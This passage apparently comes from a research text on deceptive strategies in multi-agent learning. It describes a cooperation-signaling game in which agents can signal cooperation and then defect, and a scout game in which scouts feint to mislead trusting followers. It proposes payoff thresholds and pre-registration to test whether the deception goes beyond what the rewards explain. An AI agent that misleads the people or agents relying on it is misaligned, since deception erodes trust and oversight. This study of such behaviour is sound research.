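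Other models also leave the choice of strategy open. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026), players can signal cooperation or stay silent, and then cooperate or defect depending on what their partner did. This allows eight strategies, including one that always signals cooperation and then defects. Players can therefore deceive, but they can also respond to a conflict in other ways.

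Researchers can make the test fairer by publishing the payoffs and predictions before training begins. They could also vary the penalty for each extra move in a feint. At λ = 0, misleading a trusting follower earns the scout 1 unit more than honesty, so a detour of two extra moves is worse than honest movement if the penalty is above 0.5 per move. At λ = −0.5, the gain is 3 and the limit rises to 1.5. If scouts kept feinting at penalties well above these limits, or misled followers at λ = 0.5, where doing so lowers their own reward, the payoffs could not explain the result.
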